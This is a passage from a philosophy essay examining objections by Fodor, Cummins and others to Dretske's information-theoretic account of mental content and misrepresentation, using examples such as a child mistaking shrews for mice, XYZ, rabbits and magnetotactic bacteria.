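Dretske has to explain why the girl's R is still indefinite in week 8. By his definition, R carries definite information that week, because the probability of a mouse or a shrew, given R, is 1. Ben, whose teacher rewarded him for responding to both animals, may have had exactly the same responses at the end of his lessons, and his R means "mouse or shrew". If the girl's R does not yet mean anything definite, the difference must come from something other than the information the two states carry at that point. It could be that she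 will go on to respond to mice alone and he will not, but then what her R means in week 8 depends on what happens later. If her family had moved in week 9 to a house with no animals, her R might have kept the responses it had in week 8, in which case it would already have meant "mouse or shrew" that week. The difference could also be that her teacher is not yet satisfied, but that brings in the teacher's intentions again.

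Fodor considered the reply that idealization might help. Physicists describe a pendulum as if there were no friction, and perhaps a philosopher can describe learning as if it stopped all at once. Fodor doubted that this would make the notion of a learning period rigorous enough, but he did not explain why.

Cummins's discussion of pendulums, which concerns a different theory, suggests a reason. The simple law gives the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth as 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g is the strength of gravity. The law ignores friction and air resistance, but these do not change l or g, so we can add their effects afterwards. In learning, however, the information that R carries changes between weeks 8 and 12. On Dretske's account, this changes what R will mean, rather than merely interfering with the use of a state that already has its content. If we ignored those weeks,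 we would get a different content for R, whereas ignoring friction only makes the calculated time slightly inaccurate.

### How serious the objection is

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "a relatively technical objection", and Fodor did not rely on it much. In his 1984 paper, he dismissed it, along with a complaint about innate information, as "mere limbering up". He argued against the learning period again in 1990. As Rønning reports it, this later argument depends on training being finite and on how the learner would respond to things she never met, not on the lack of a clear end point.

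"Technical" seems a fair description of the problem about dates. If Dretske had found a good criterion that left only a few weeks in doubt, those weeks would have been a poor reason to reject his account. The circularity is more serious. The most natural criterion is that learning ends when the learner has mastered the concept "mouse", but this assumes that R means "mouse" and not "mouse or shrew", which is what the account has to explain to solve the disjunction problem.

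For the sake of his main argument, Fodor granted Dretske a sharp end to the learning period. He imagined a trainee who learns without error until "a whistle blows (or whatever)" and the training is over. He then asked what the trainee would have done if the thing that later causes the mistake had appeared before the whistle.

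## Fodor's second objection: what the learner would have done

Suppose a learner has 400 lessons. Each includes a mouse, along with kittens, slippers and balls of wool, but never a shrew. R occurs in response to all 400 mice and to nothing else. The learning period then ends, and a week later a shrew appears and triggers R.

On Dretske's account, R means "mouse", so the learner now has a false belief. Fodor objected that the account "ignores relevant counterfactuals", which are claims about what would have happened had things been different. If the shrew had run across the same floor a week before the whistle, it would presumably have set R off then too. Fodor thought this showed that R had meant "mouse or shrew" all along.

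### The argument step by step

1. R carries the information that some condition holds only if a law connects R with that condition.
2. A law covers what would happen as well as what does happen.
3. The shrew set R off after the whistle, and the whistle did not change the learner. So a shrew that appeared in the same way before the whistle would also have set R off.
4. The law that held during training therefore connected R with mice or shrews, and not with mice alone.
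5. So the information that R carried during training was "mouse or shrew".
6. On Dretske's account that information is R's content, so the learner's belief about the shrew is true.

Fodor called this problem "internal" because it arises from Dretske's own premises. It would remain even if someone found a good way to tell when learning ends.

The argument also applies to anything else that might set R off later. If a dose of LSD would do it, the same dose during training would presumably have done it too, so R's content must include LSD. Dretske needs the later causes to set R off, because otherwise there would be no mistakes to explain. But the learner was already prone to respond to them during training, and this affects what information R carried then. According to the University of Houston notes, what R indicates depends on the learner's dispositions, that is, on what would set R off,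 regardless of what she happened to meet in her lessons.

In 1990 Fodor put the argument as a dilemma, using a learner who sees a cat on a dark night and thinks "dog". If such a cat would have caused the same thought during training, the thought means "dog or cat on a dark night" and is true of the cat. If it would not have, Fodor argued, we have no reason to think that it could cause the thought afterwards, so there is no mistake. He added that finite training always leaves out indefinitely many kinds of thing. A teacher who includes shrews, for example, will still have left out voles and clockwork mice.

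The second half of the dilemma can fail when a learner has changed since her training. Suppose that her eyesight has failed by the time she is seventy, and that a shrew on a table in daylight now triggers R, though it would not have when she was six. Step 3 is then false, and Dretske can say that she is mistaken. Fodor's 1984 version avoids this difficulty by stipulating that whatever causes the later mistake would have had the same effect during training. The stipulation is fair, because many ordinary mistakes are like this. The learner who sees the shrew in the kitchen is as perceptive as she was a week earlier, and a theory of error has to cover her mistake too.

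### Working out the probability

On Dretske's definition, R carries the information that there is a mouse only if the probability of a mouse, given R, is 1. R occurred 400 times in the lessons, and a mouse was there each time, so if we count only what happened in the lessons, the probability seems to be 1.

Now count what could have happened. Suppose that 95% of the animals that could have appeared were mice and 5% were shrews, and that R would have occurred in response to every mouse and to 90% of the shrews. Out of 1,000 such animals, 950 mice and 45 shrews would have set R off. So

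Pr(mouse, given R) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.95 / 0.995 ≈ 0.955.

The probability of a mouse, given R, was less than 1, so R did not carry the information that there was a mouse, even during training. The probability of a mouse or a shrew, given R, was 1, so R carried the information that there was a mouse or a shrew.

The 5% figure is invented, and it is hard to say how anyone would find the true one, since we could count the animals in the house, in the street or in the whole country. But Fodor's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. If only one animal in a thousand could have been a shrew, the probability of a mouse, given R, would be about 0.9991. That probability would be 1 only if no shrew could have appeared, or if no shrew that appeared would have set R off.

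Dretske could not dismiss the shrews as too rare to matter. In the *Précis* he describes someone who sees Jimmy come through the door and believes that Jimmy is home. Jimmy has a twin, Johnny, who rarely comes home so early. Dretske held that as long as it could be Johnny, even if that is extremely unlikely, the observer lacks the information that it is Jimmy. Johnny does not have to come home for this to be true, and likewise a shrew does not have to turn up during the lessons.

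A lower threshold of the kind Suppes preferred may look more useful here. With a threshold of 0.9, a probability of 0.955 is high enough for R to carry the information "mouse". Dretske's rule selects "mouse" over "mouse or shrew" because it is more specific, so the rule and the lower threshold together seem to give the right answer.

But together they can also make the content too narrow. Suppose that 4% of mice are white, and that white mice set R off as reliably as the others. Of the 995 animals that would set R off, 912 are mice that are not white. Given R, the probability of a mouse that is not white is about 0.917, which also passes the threshold. "Mouse that is not white" is more specific than "mouse", so the rule now selects it, and a learner who sees a white mouse and goes into R is mistaken. With a threshold of 1 this cannot happen, because a single white mouse that could set R off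 keeps "not white" out of the content, but the content then includes shrews too.

### Dretske's own reliance on counterfactuals

Dretske himself needed step 2 to distinguish information from coincidence. He relied on it to explain why the thermometer in his example carried no information about the room next door, even though both rooms were at 72°F.

In the *Précis* he also imagined that every sphere in some area happens to be plastic. A brain state could then carry the information that a thing is spherical but not that it is plastic, provided that no law connects the two. The case of the mice is similar. Every small grey animal with a long tail in the lessons was a mouse, but no law says that such animals must be mice. If R responds to the size, colour and tail, then by Dretske's reasoning it carries the information that there is an animal of that sort, but not that there is a mouse.

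Dretske's test of the water learner with rust and air also relies on a counterfactual, because it depends on how she would respond to things that her lessons left out. The test implies that the water learner does not mean "contains oxygen", but it also implies that the mouse learner means "mouse or shrew", because the mouse learner would respond to a shrew much as she responds to a mouse.

The test rests on Dretske's principle that what a child has learned depends on which properties of the signal cause her response. He therefore cannot defend the mouse learner just by pointing out that the light from a mouse differs from the light from a shrew. The light may well carry the information that there is a mouse, but if R would occur without the features peculiar to mice, R is not a response to those features.

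### The learner who met only XYZ

A year before Fodor's paper appeared, Dretske had applied the same reasoning to a learner who met only one of two things that would have affected her in the same way. The example uses XYZ, an imaginary liquid, made famous by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. According to Fodor, Dretske (1983), in *The epistemology of belief*, considered a planet with both H₂O and XYZ, where a learner acquires her concept of water from samples of XYZ alone. Dretske concluded that when she believes that something is water, she believes that it is either H₂O or XYZ.

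H₂O never set off this learner's state during her lessons, and it enters the content only because it would have done so if she had met it. Fodor took this as evidence that Dretske accepted a strong "principle of charity", on which a symbol represents whatever it correlates with best, once we include the things that would have caused it. If we replace XYZ with mice and H₂O with shrews, we get the case of the 400 lessons, and Dretske's reasoning gives R the content "mouse or shrew".

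Dretske had accepted the main premise of the objection, but used it for another purpose. In his 1983 paper he argues that the information a creature can pick up limits what it can believe. A system that cannot process the information that something is Q cannot represent anything as Q. On a planet with both H₂O and XYZ, someone who cannot tell them apart never gets the information that a sample is XYZ, because it could be H₂O. She therefore cannot have a belief about XYZ alone. This seems right, and few people would say she was mistaken each time she drank some H₂O and thought "water". It is harder to accept that a child with a picture-book idea of mice is right when she takes a shrew for a mouse.

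Dretske could try to distinguish the two learners by what they can find out. The water learner cannot tell H₂O from XYZ in any light or at any distance, whereas many children who confuse mice with shrews on a dark evening can tell them apart on a table. Dretske's limit allows those children to believe that something is a mouse, because they can sometimes get that information. But a child who can have beliefs about mice may still be in a state that means something broader. To show that R means "mouse", Dretske would have to explain why only the occasions when the child can tell the animals apart fix its content.

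### Counting only the lessons that took place

Dretske might answer Fodor that only the actual training matters. All 400 tokens of R occurred in response to mice, and whether a shrew would have caused R is irrelevant because no shrew was present. This reply fits an account that bases content on history.

It also gives up the lawful connection in Dretske's definition, which causes trouble with mice as well as shrews. If only the actual lessons count, the probability that the animal is one of those 400 particular mice, given R, is also 1. That information is more specific than "mouse", so by Dretske's rule it becomes R's content. The learner will then be wrong about the next mouse she meets, because it was not one of the 400.

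To avoid this, Dretske has to say that R carries no information about those particular mice, since other mice would have set it off just as well. That is true, but it is a claim about what would have happened with animals that never appeared in the lessons. If he relies on it to include the 401st mouse, he needs a reason for ignoring the equally true claim that a shrew would have set R off. The obvious reason is that a shrew isn't a mouse, but this helps only if we already know that R is supposed to be about mice.

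A defender could still appeal to the learner's actual past but use it differently, as Dretske later did when he appealed to the rewards a learner has received. A defender of the 1981 account cannot do this without changing it, because the account ties content to information, which depends on more than the actual past.

### Treating the absence of shrews as a channel condition

Dretske's definition does let us ignore some possibilities, such as the weakening of an instrument's spring. Perhaps we can treat the absence of shrews during training in the same way, as a channel condition. Until the whistle, R would then carry the information that there is a mouse, and afterwards shrews could cause mistakes.

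The reply needs a reason for excluding shrews during the learning period but counting them afterwards. The reason cannot be that counting them earlier would spoil the result. Nor is it enough that no shrews appeared during the learning period. Similarly, Johnny's absence does not give the observer at the door the information that it is Jimmy.

A better reason is that something kept the shrews out. If each animal had a one in twenty chance of being a shrew, the probability of 400 lessons without one would be 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 800 million, which is too low to put down to luck. More likely, the teacher chose the animals and always chose mice. Her selection was then a stable feature of the lessons, like a sound spring, and it stopped when they ended. The defender can therefore point to a real difference between the two periods, which the objection about dates had not ruled out.

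But Dretske's verdict about XYZ counts against using the difference in this way. The learner's samples were all XYZ, and if someone had selected them, H₂O could not have got into the lessons either. Dretske still gave her belief the content "H₂O or XYZ". He considered what she would have responded to on a planet with both liquids, and did not treat the choice of samples as fixed. If he now treats the choice of mice as fixed, he has to explain why treating the choice of XYZ samples as fixed would not give her a belief about XYZ alone.

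It is also unclear how R could owe its content to the teacher's selection. During the lessons, R distinguishes mice from kittens and slippers, but only the teacher distinguishes them from shrews. Her selection may ensure that every token of R occurs with a mouse, but it doesn't make the learner sensitive to the difference between mice and shrews. On Dretske's own principle, what the learner acquires depends on the properties that cause the learner's response, and these are the same whether or not someone keeps shrews out.

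A natural barrier might keep shrews out more thoroughly than a teacher can. Suppose a girl grows up on an island that has mice but no shrews, and a ship brings shrews when she is ten. It seems fair to treat their earlier absence as a channel condition, since no shrew could have reached her. R then means "mouse", and she makes a mistake when she sees her first shrew.

Fodor later suggested something similar for his own theory. *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy* (Aydede 1997) quotes a note in which Fodor supposes that a speaker's word "water" has no disjunctive content if the speaker could not reach the nearest XYZ in a lifetime. If XYZ is so close that the speaker has never come across any only by accident, the word does have disjunctive content. Aydede illustrates the proposal with two communities in different parts of a wood. One has only H₂O and the other only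 XYZ, nobody can travel between them, and nobody in either community could tell the liquids apart. On Fodor's proposal, their words for the local liquid differ in content, although the speakers would respond to any sample in the same way.

Aydede objects that this rules out counterfactuals that Fodor's theory needs. Fodor wanted to explain how a thought can be about unicorns by saying that unicorns would cause it if they existed. If we leave out causes that nobody could really meet, we leave out unicorns as well. The difficulty is less pressing for Dretske because his account concerns simple concepts that people learn from samples, and nobody learns the concept of a unicorn that way.

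The proposal gives Dretske little help with ordinary mistakes, though. A shrew that crosses the kitchen a week after the last lesson was presumably living nearby during the lessons, and the learner missed it only by chance. It is therefore close enough to count by Fodor's standard of distance. Shrews that were out of reach during training can cause a later mistake only if the world changes, as it did when the ship arrived, or the learner goes to live among them.

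So a girl on the mainland could have the same 400 lessons as the girl on the island, and respond in the same way for the rest of her life. If there were shrews in the next garden, her R would mean "mouse or shrew", and she would never be wrong about a shrew. Dretske had already accepted that content can depend on a learner's surroundings in this way, because his verdict about XYZ depended on there being two liquids on the planet. But most children who take shrews for mice are like the girl on the mainland, so the reply doesn't explain their mistakes.

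### Treating good light as a channel condition

Good light is a more promising channel condition than the absence of shrews, because Dretske had said from the beginning that the signals during training must be good. After twelve weeks of lessons, the child's R responded only to mice when the light was good, so a shrew in one of those well-lit lessons would not have caused R. Fodor's argument depends on a shrew in a dim hallway. Dretske can reply that dim light was never part of the training, so what would have happened in it does not affect what information R carried.

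This reply fits the account better than the others do, and it doesn't require the world to be free of shrews. But it assumes that we can tell which of the things that affect R are background conditions and which R is about. Fodor questioned that assumption with the example of a coin in his pocket. The coin expands slightly when it gets warmer, and both his body and the surrounding air can warm it. If the temperature of either one is fixed, the coin's diameter varies with the temperature of the other. Nothing about the coin makes one temperature what it represents and the other a background condition.

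R also depends on two things, the animal and the light. If we keep the light good and let the animal vary, R carries information about whether there is a mouse. If we instead fix the animal, so that only shrews ever run past the child, R occurs only in poor light and carries the information that the light is poor. We don't think that R is about the light, but we need a reason for fixing the light and letting the animal vary.

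We usually know what an instrument is for. When a voltmeter reads zero because its terminals have corroded, Fodor notes, we say that the reading is wrong, not that it means "no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know that the device is for measuring voltage. People made the voltmeter for this purpose, but nobody made R, and Dretske cannot use the teacher's purpose instead. Fodor thought that a purpose could settle what R means only if it was natural, that is, independent of anyone's intentions.

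Suppose Dretske does find a reason to specify good light, so that R means "mouse" when the light is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why R should keep this content when the light gets worse. R might mean "mouse" in good light and "mouse or shrew" in bad light, so applying it to the shrew in the hallway would not be a mistake. Or R might always mean "mouse in good light", and then the child's belief would be false even if the animal in the dim hallway were a mouse.

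Fodor makes a related point about tree rings. In normal conditions a tree adds one ring a year, so the rings show its age. Suppose wood-boring insects leave marks that count as extra rings. The rings would have shown the tree's age if conditions had been normal, but it doesn't follow that they now misrepresent its age. They might instead represent the insects' damage.

Dretske can reply, as he couldn't for the tree, that each token of R inherits its content from the type, so if the tokens in good light determine that content, the token in the hallway has it too. This explains why R wouldn't change its meaning at dusk, but not why the tokens in good light should determine the content, when the child's response to a shrew in the dark was just as much a fact about R during those twelve weeks. The fact that the lessons took place in good light doesn't explain it either. The lessons were supposed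 to matter because of the information R carried during them, and we can't say what that information was until we know whether to hold the light fixed.

### What the teacher would have corrected

Fodor himself suggested another reply Dretske could make. If a shrew had set R off during training, the teacher would have corrected the child, but she would not have corrected the child for responding to a mouse. Dretske could therefore say that R means "mouse", even though a shrew would also have set it off, because the teacher would have disapproved of the response to a shrew.

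Fodor thought that neither he nor Dretske could accept this. Dretske couldn't accept it because it abandons the idea that a state's content depends on how it is connected with the world. Two children's states could have the same lawful connections but different contents because the children had different teachers. Fodor couldn't accept it because the teacher would correct the child only if she intended to reward responses to mice and nothing else, and a naturalistic account cannot rely on intentions.

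Correction may not require an intention. Clara, who lost her teacher in week 8, learned because mice ate her cheese and shrews left it. A shrew that fooled her would have left the cheese too, and this would have discouraged the response without anyone intending it. One could also build a feeding machine that releases a sweet when it detects a mouse. So Fodor's complaint about intentions does not apply to every kind of correction. His other complaint still does, because content would depend on what the feedback would have been, and not only on the information that R carried.

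Feedback may also be imperfect at telling mice from shrews. Of the 995 animals out of 1,000 that would have set R off, 45 were shrews. Suppose the teacher would have recognised 40 of these shrews and corrected the child, but would have taken the other five for mice and praised her. The probability of a mouse, given R and no correction, is then 950/955, or about 0.995. This is closer to 1 than before, but the uncorrected responses would still be to "mouse or shrew". The same problem would arise with a machine if a few shrews could set off its detector, and with the cheese if a hungry shrew would sometimes eat it.

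We would naturally say that the teacher mistook five shrews for mice, and that these mistakes should not affect what the child learned. Calling them mistakes assumes that the teacher's own state means "mouse" and not "mouse or shrew".

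## Mistakes made while learning, and concepts never learned

Teachers sometimes take a shrew for a mouse, but children learning the word "mouse" make such mistakes far more often, applying it to shrews, voles and hamsters, especially at first. Yet on Dretske's account, R can mean "mouse" only if it indicated mice without fail when it got its content. The University of Houston notes object that this makes error impossible during learning, when we would expect it to be most common and when the point is to reduce it.

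### Cummins's dilemma

In his 1989 book, Robert Cummins turned this complaint into a dilemma in *Covariance III*, the chapter on Dretske. Dretske has to say which situations count as learning situations, and Cummins thinks neither available answer works.

Suppose the learning period consists of the ordinary situations in which children and animals learn. A child glimpses mice in the garden, looks at picture books and listens to an older brother who isn't sure himself. She never becomes perfect at recognising mice, so R's content is "mouse or shrew", and she can never mistake a shrew for a mouse.

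If instead a situation counts as a learning situation only when it produces a perfect indicator, there may be no learning situations. The account would then explain none of people's false beliefs about mice.

A long run of correct answers does not show that a learner is perfect. Someone who responds wrongly in 0.75% of lessons has about a 5% chance of getting through 400 lessons without a mistake (0.9925⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Suppes gives a more general reason for doubt. From the eighteenth century onwards, scientists developed a theory of error that allowed for errors whose causes nobody can identify and remove. Dretske had written that no one hesitates to say that a boiler attendant who consults the pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replied that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads. If a well-made gauge still has some error, a child's brain probably does too.

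Some lessons contain no example of the thing the learner is meant to learn about. Cohen reports an objection by the philosopher Barry Loewer about a child who learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. Every token of the word during her lessons carries information about pictures of aardvarks, yet it seems she could learn that the word refers to the animals. Cummins uses a similar example against Fodor. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. A girl named Broomhilda has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one, but she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. Cummins thinks that her mental state means "mouse", although only shrews have ever caused it.

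Dretske can answer both examples. The child with the book presumably already knows that pictures show things, and Broomhilda knows a fact that distinguishes mice from shrews. Each is using concepts she already has, whereas Dretske's account is about simple concepts learned from samples. The answer is fair, but it narrows the account, because children in cities learn about many animals from books.

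### The learning period as a stand-in for ideal conditions

Dretske's best reply to the dilemma is that he required perfection only when the signals were good. Cummins thinks this reply shows the purpose of the learning period. A philosopher who explains content by indication, which Cummins calls covariation, can allow for false beliefs only by saying that there "would be covariation if things were nice". Dretske added that things really are nice during lessons. On this reading, his learners never err because ideal conditions are defined as conditions without error.

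Dennis Stampe appealed to good conditions before Dretske did, in a 1977 paper that helped start the modern discussion of causal theories of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called them "fidelity conditions". In a very bad year a tree may not grow enough to add a ring, so a thirteen-year-old tree may have only twelve. We could still say that its rings misrepresent its age, because in normal conditions it would have had thirteen.

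On a theory of this kind, the good conditions need never have held. A child taught only in a dim cellar could have a state that means "mouse", provided that only mice would set it off in good conditions. This avoids Cummins's dilemma, since nobody ever has to have been perfect. Dretske's version has the different advantage that it is based on something that actually happened to the learner, which helps to explain how R came to have a content at all.

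Both versions need an account of which conditions are ideal, and early mistakes make this harder to give. In week 4 of the child's lessons, voles set R off even in good light, because the child could not yet tell them from mice. To exclude the voles, ideal conditions would have to include a learner who can already tell the two apart. We would require this only if we already took R to mean "mouse" rather than "small furry animal".

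Cummins makes a similar point about giving an animal a fair chance of setting off the right state. On the computational theory of cognition, which he is examining, a learner recognises an animal by drawing inferences from stored knowledge. A mouse has a fair chance only if the learner pays attention and reasons correctly from the right knowledge. But knowledge has content, so these conditions cannot explain where content comes from.

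Cohen adds that the ideal conditions for one belief can depend on the contents of others. Someone who thinks aardvarks are too small to see will not come to believe there is one in the room, however good the light is.

A naturalist might point to an example instead of describing the ideal conditions. They could pick one lesson in which a mouse set R off, and say that ideal conditions are conditions like those. This uses no word for meaning or belief. But other situations could resemble the lesson in many ways, since it took place in daylight, on a Tuesday, with a brown mouse and no shrews nearby. Cummins argues that there is no principled way to generalise from the example, and the similarities that seem to matter are the ones that help a learner recognise mice.

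In *Information and Information Processing*, a doctoral thesis on Dretske's theory, Chater (1989) goes further and denies that a signal carries any information absolutely. What it carries depends on an idealisation, meaning a choice of which possibilities to consider. In one of his examples, a footprint in a flowerbed where a gardener often walks may still carry the information that a murderer left through the window, if the gardener has in fact spent the last two weeks on the rhododendrons. On Chater's view, R indicated mice perfectly in week 12 only under an idealisation that leaves out dim light and random firing in the child's brain. Dretske accepted some of this arbitrariness in his account of knowledge. It does more damage to his account of content, because our choice of idealisation would then decide whether a child's belief about a shrew was false.

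### Were the early mistakes false beliefs?

The Houston notes suggest a reply to the objection that Dretske's account rules out error during learning, though they leave open whether the reply is plausible. An animal can go wrong by doing something bad for it, whether or not it believes anything false. Perhaps all the mistakes an animal makes early in learning are of this kind, and it can have false beliefs only once its state has content.

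Suppose that in week 4 the child sees a vole and says "mouse". Her teacher says "No" and withholds the raisin she gives for right answers. We can describe all this without mentioning a false belief. The vole triggered R, R led the child to say "mouse", she got no raisin, and R became slightly less likely to occur in response to voles. We can also explain why it sounds as if the child believed something false. Adults had settled the meaning of the English word "mouse" before she was born, so what she said was false in English, even if she did not yet have a state that meant "mouse".

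For the first few weeks this seems right. But in week 13 the shrew in the hallway sets R off, the child says "mouse", and her teacher corrects her in the same way. The same description fits, since she says a word, gets no raisin, and R changes slightly. Yet Dretske counts this as a false belief. The only difference is that R is now supposed to have its content, so the reply works only if something marks the end of learning.

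It is also less convincing as the child improves. Suppose that in week 11 she says "mouse", notices a long pointed snout and says "No, it isn't" before her teacher can speak. This is hard to describe without saying that she took the animal for a mouse and then changed her mind. Dretske could say that R already meant "mouse" by then, but her learning period still had a week left.

Even where the reply succeeds, it does not answer Cummins's objection. If shrews triggered R during the lessons that matter, R did not carry the information that there was a mouse, whether we call those tokens of R false beliefs or failures of behaviour.

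### Accepting less than perfection

Dretske could instead lower the probability that his definition requires from 1 to, say, 0.9. Ordinary learners would meet that threshold, and some of their tokens could be false even during the learning period. This would deal with Cummins's dilemma directly, but Dretske would have to give up the tie between information and knowledge, which was one of his reasons for requiring a probability of 1.

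But R's information would then depend on how common shrews were and so, oddly, on which animals a teacher chose to show. Suppose that a learner's R responds to every mouse and to one shrew in ten. If her teacher shows her 100 mice and 100 shrews, 110 animals set R off, and the probability of a mouse, given R, is 100/110, or about 0.91, which passes the threshold. If the teacher instead shows her 100 mice and 300 shrews, 130 animals set R off, and the probability falls to about 0.77. R then doesn't carry the information "mouse", although the learner is just as good at telling the animals apart. A teacher who gave her more practice with the animals she found hardest could prevent her from acquiring the concept.

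Suppes's examples raise another difficulty. He imagines calling his lawyer, who is on vacation. The office does not know exactly where the lawyer is but has some information about his travel plans, from which Suppes concludes that he is almost certainly on the East Coast. Suppes is right that we call this information. But if the lawyer changed his plans and went to Denver, it may still be true that, given the original plans, he was almost certainly on the East Coast. Similarly, if R carried the information that there was probably a mouse, that information would not be false if the animal was a shrew. To explain how R could give rise to a false belief, Dretske would have to drop the "probably" when the information became R's content. He would need a reason for dropping it, and Suppes, who was defending a view of information and not a theory of false belief, does not provide one.

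### Concepts that nobody learns

An innate concept has no learning period, however broadly we define one. Cummins objects that Dretske's account covers only learned representations, but the computational theory of cognition treats a great deal as innate. If he is right, the account leaves out many of the states that can misrepresent.

One response is to deny that unlearned states have content. The Houston notes ask whether this might be "a feature rather than a defect" of the account. It might be for some states. For example, a newborn animal that flinches at a looming shadow may be reacting without believing that anything is coming.

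Dretske did not take this way out. In the *Précis* he allows that people may be born with some of the relevant structures already formed, and he refers readers to the discussion of innate concepts in chapter 9 of his book. He answered that natural selection does for innate concepts what learning does for the others. Evolution shaped the structure to carry certain information, and this information is its content, so an animal can misrepresent something on its first day of life.

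The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that fits this answer. By chance, some rabbits have neurons that fire, more or less reliably, when a dog is near, and the firing makes the rabbits freeze. Because dogs are less likely to notice them, these rabbits have more offspring, which inherit the neurons. After many generations, most of the rabbits have these neurons. The ancestors' encounters with dogs correspond to the lessons, and their survival to the teacher's approval.

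But nobody made sure that the ancestors got good signals, as a teacher can by choosing a well-lit table. The rabbits had to react to whatever they saw or heard, often at dusk and through long grass. "More or less reliably" also means a probability well below 1, and selection may have had no tendency to raise it. Suppose that a rabbit loses one unit of feeding time by freezing, and that failing to freeze when a dog is near does as much harm as losing a hundred units. Freezing is then better on average whenever the chance of a dog is above one in a hundred. Selection could favour neurons that fired ninety-five times at deer or the wind for every five times that they fired at a dog.

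In that case, no generation's neurons carried the information that there was a dog. The information they carried was closer to "something is moving in the grass". If that is their content, the ninety-five supposed false alarms were all true. Lowering the threshold does not help, because no sensible threshold is as low as 0.05. Cummins found perfect indication implausible in a classroom, and it is even less likely among rabbits.

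Fodor's objection about what would have happened also applies to the rabbits' ancestors. Anything that looked enough like a dog would have set off the neurons, so we could say that selection favoured rabbits that were sensitive to things that look like dogs. According to the encyclopedia, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replied that the neurons helped the rabbits by enabling them to avoid dogs, which eat rabbits, whereas things that merely look like dogs don't. Nicholas Agar answered that, by this reasoning, the neurons should mean something like "predator of such and such a kind", since dogs mattered because they were predators. Cohen describes the same uncertainty in frogs. A state in a frog's brain makes it snap at flies. Where all the small moving black things are flies and all the frog's food is flies, snapping at flies, at small moving black things or at food puts the same things in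 its stomach.

Fodor also doubted that natural selection could work on details as fine as what one group of neurons responds to. It might enlarge a brain or set aside a region for recognising faces, but the brain is very plastic and differs a good deal between individuals. If selection fixed the content of every representation, people would have to be born with ideas of cars, skyscrapers and movie stars. This is a strong objection to a theory that relies on selection alone, but it hardly affects Dretske's account, because he needed selection only for innate concepts and could attribute the rest to learning.

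The reply about dogs and their look-alikes is Dretske's most promising, but it would require a bigger concession from him. It works even if most of the firings were false alarms, because only the firings that saved rabbits' lives count, and dogs caused those. But in the 1981 account, the information a state carried determines its content, and the rabbits' neurons did not carry the information that there was a dog. To say that they mean "dog", Dretske would have to appeal to the benefit that preserved them. He could say the same about a child's R, which mice helped to preserve by eating the cheese she put out, even if shrews sometimes set it off during her lessons.

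## Dretske's later theory: functions acquired through learning

Dretske later developed a theory in which benefits to the learner help determine content. In his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", he explained error by the functions of internal states. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he explained how rewards give a learner's states their functions. Functions look useful to a theory of error because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. For example, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood.

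### Functional meaning

Dretske began the 1986 paper with natural signs, such as tracks, dark clouds and ringing doorbells. As Slater points out, he set a weaker condition for them than he had for information. A ringing doorbell means that someone is at the door, although no law of nature connects the two. It has this meaning only because squirrels and woodpeckers don't in fact ring doorbells. If doorbells were made of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, a ringing doorbell would no longer mean that someone is there.

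This makes natural signs easier to find, but it leaves open how reliable a sign has to be. Slater imagines a retired psychologist who trains pigeons to press doorbells. As more of the pigeons get loose in the neighbourhood, a ring becomes a less reliable sign of a visitor. Slater argues that the point at which it stops being a sign depends on what people want. Someone who badly wants a visit from a cosmetics seller, for example, might accept many false rings. A naturalist cannot let meaning depend on such wishes, and Dretske had avoided the problem in 1981 by requiring a probability of 1.

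Natural meaning cannot be false, so Dretske defined a second kind, functional meaning, which can be. Let d be an instrument or a state, and w the thing it concerns. Then d's being G functionally means that w is F if and only if

- d has the function of indicating what condition w is in, and
- d performs this function partly by being G to indicate that w is F.

A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. When it works, its needle points to "full" only if the tank is full of fuel. If someone fills the tank with water, the needle still points to "full" and so misrepresents what is in the tank. Requiring a representation to have such a function also explains why many reliable signs represent nothing. Cummins gives the example of sunburn, which goes with too much ultraviolet light but does not have the function of indicating it.

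Slater thinks this was mostly a change of emphasis and vocabulary, though others had seen a larger break with the 1981 book. She has good evidence. In the 1986 paper, Dretske wrote that the book had defined a structure's content as the information "it was developed to carry (hence, acquired the function of carrying)". In the book itself, he had compared content to the job of a mark on a map and asked what information natural selection designed innate structures to carry. Both accounts also explain error by letting a token inherit its content from its type.

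But the formal definition in the 1981 book does not mention functions. Once Dretske relied on functions openly, he needed a way to find out what a state's function is, and natural functions have no designer to consult.

### Bacteria that swim by magnets

His best-known example is a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line it up with the earth's magnetic field like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope downwards towards magnetic north, so a bacterium that swims north also swims down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere have their magnets reversed, so they swim south and also go down. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, it swims up towards the surface and dies. A bar magnet held near a northern bacterium can have the same result.

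The magnets have misrepresented where the safe water is if their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water. But their function can also be described more modestly, as indicating the direction of the surrounding magnetic field. They did this perfectly in both cases, so on that description they made no mistake. Cummins calls the first description liberal and the second conservative. On the conservative description, almost nothing could count as an error unless the magnets lost their polarity or something stopped them from turning.

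The same reasoning would remove the child's mistake about the shrew. Perhaps R's function is only to indicate that something small, grey and long-tailed is in view. The shrew in the hallway fit that description, so R performed its function. We can redescribe any apparent error about something distant as a correct representation of something nearer.

Even if the magnets are there because they keep bacteria away from oxygen, they can do this by indicating only the magnetic field. Dretske discussed a similar case in fruit flies, which have a light-sensitive organ that helps them reach humid places, since dark places tend to be humid. He agreed that the organ has the function of getting flies to humid places. But it can do this just by indicating how bright the light is, so nothing in the fly needs to have the function of indicating humidity.

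Slater thinks Dretske gave up too easily. The bacteria would probably never have evolved such magnets if the field had pointed away from safe water as often as toward it, so the field alone cannot explain why they have them. This is a good reason to prefer a liberal description, but it does not decide between "oxygen-free water", "down" and "away from death", which all coincided while the magnets evolved. Dretske concluded that these bacteria are too simple to have a clear capacity for misrepresentation.

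### Many cues for one condition

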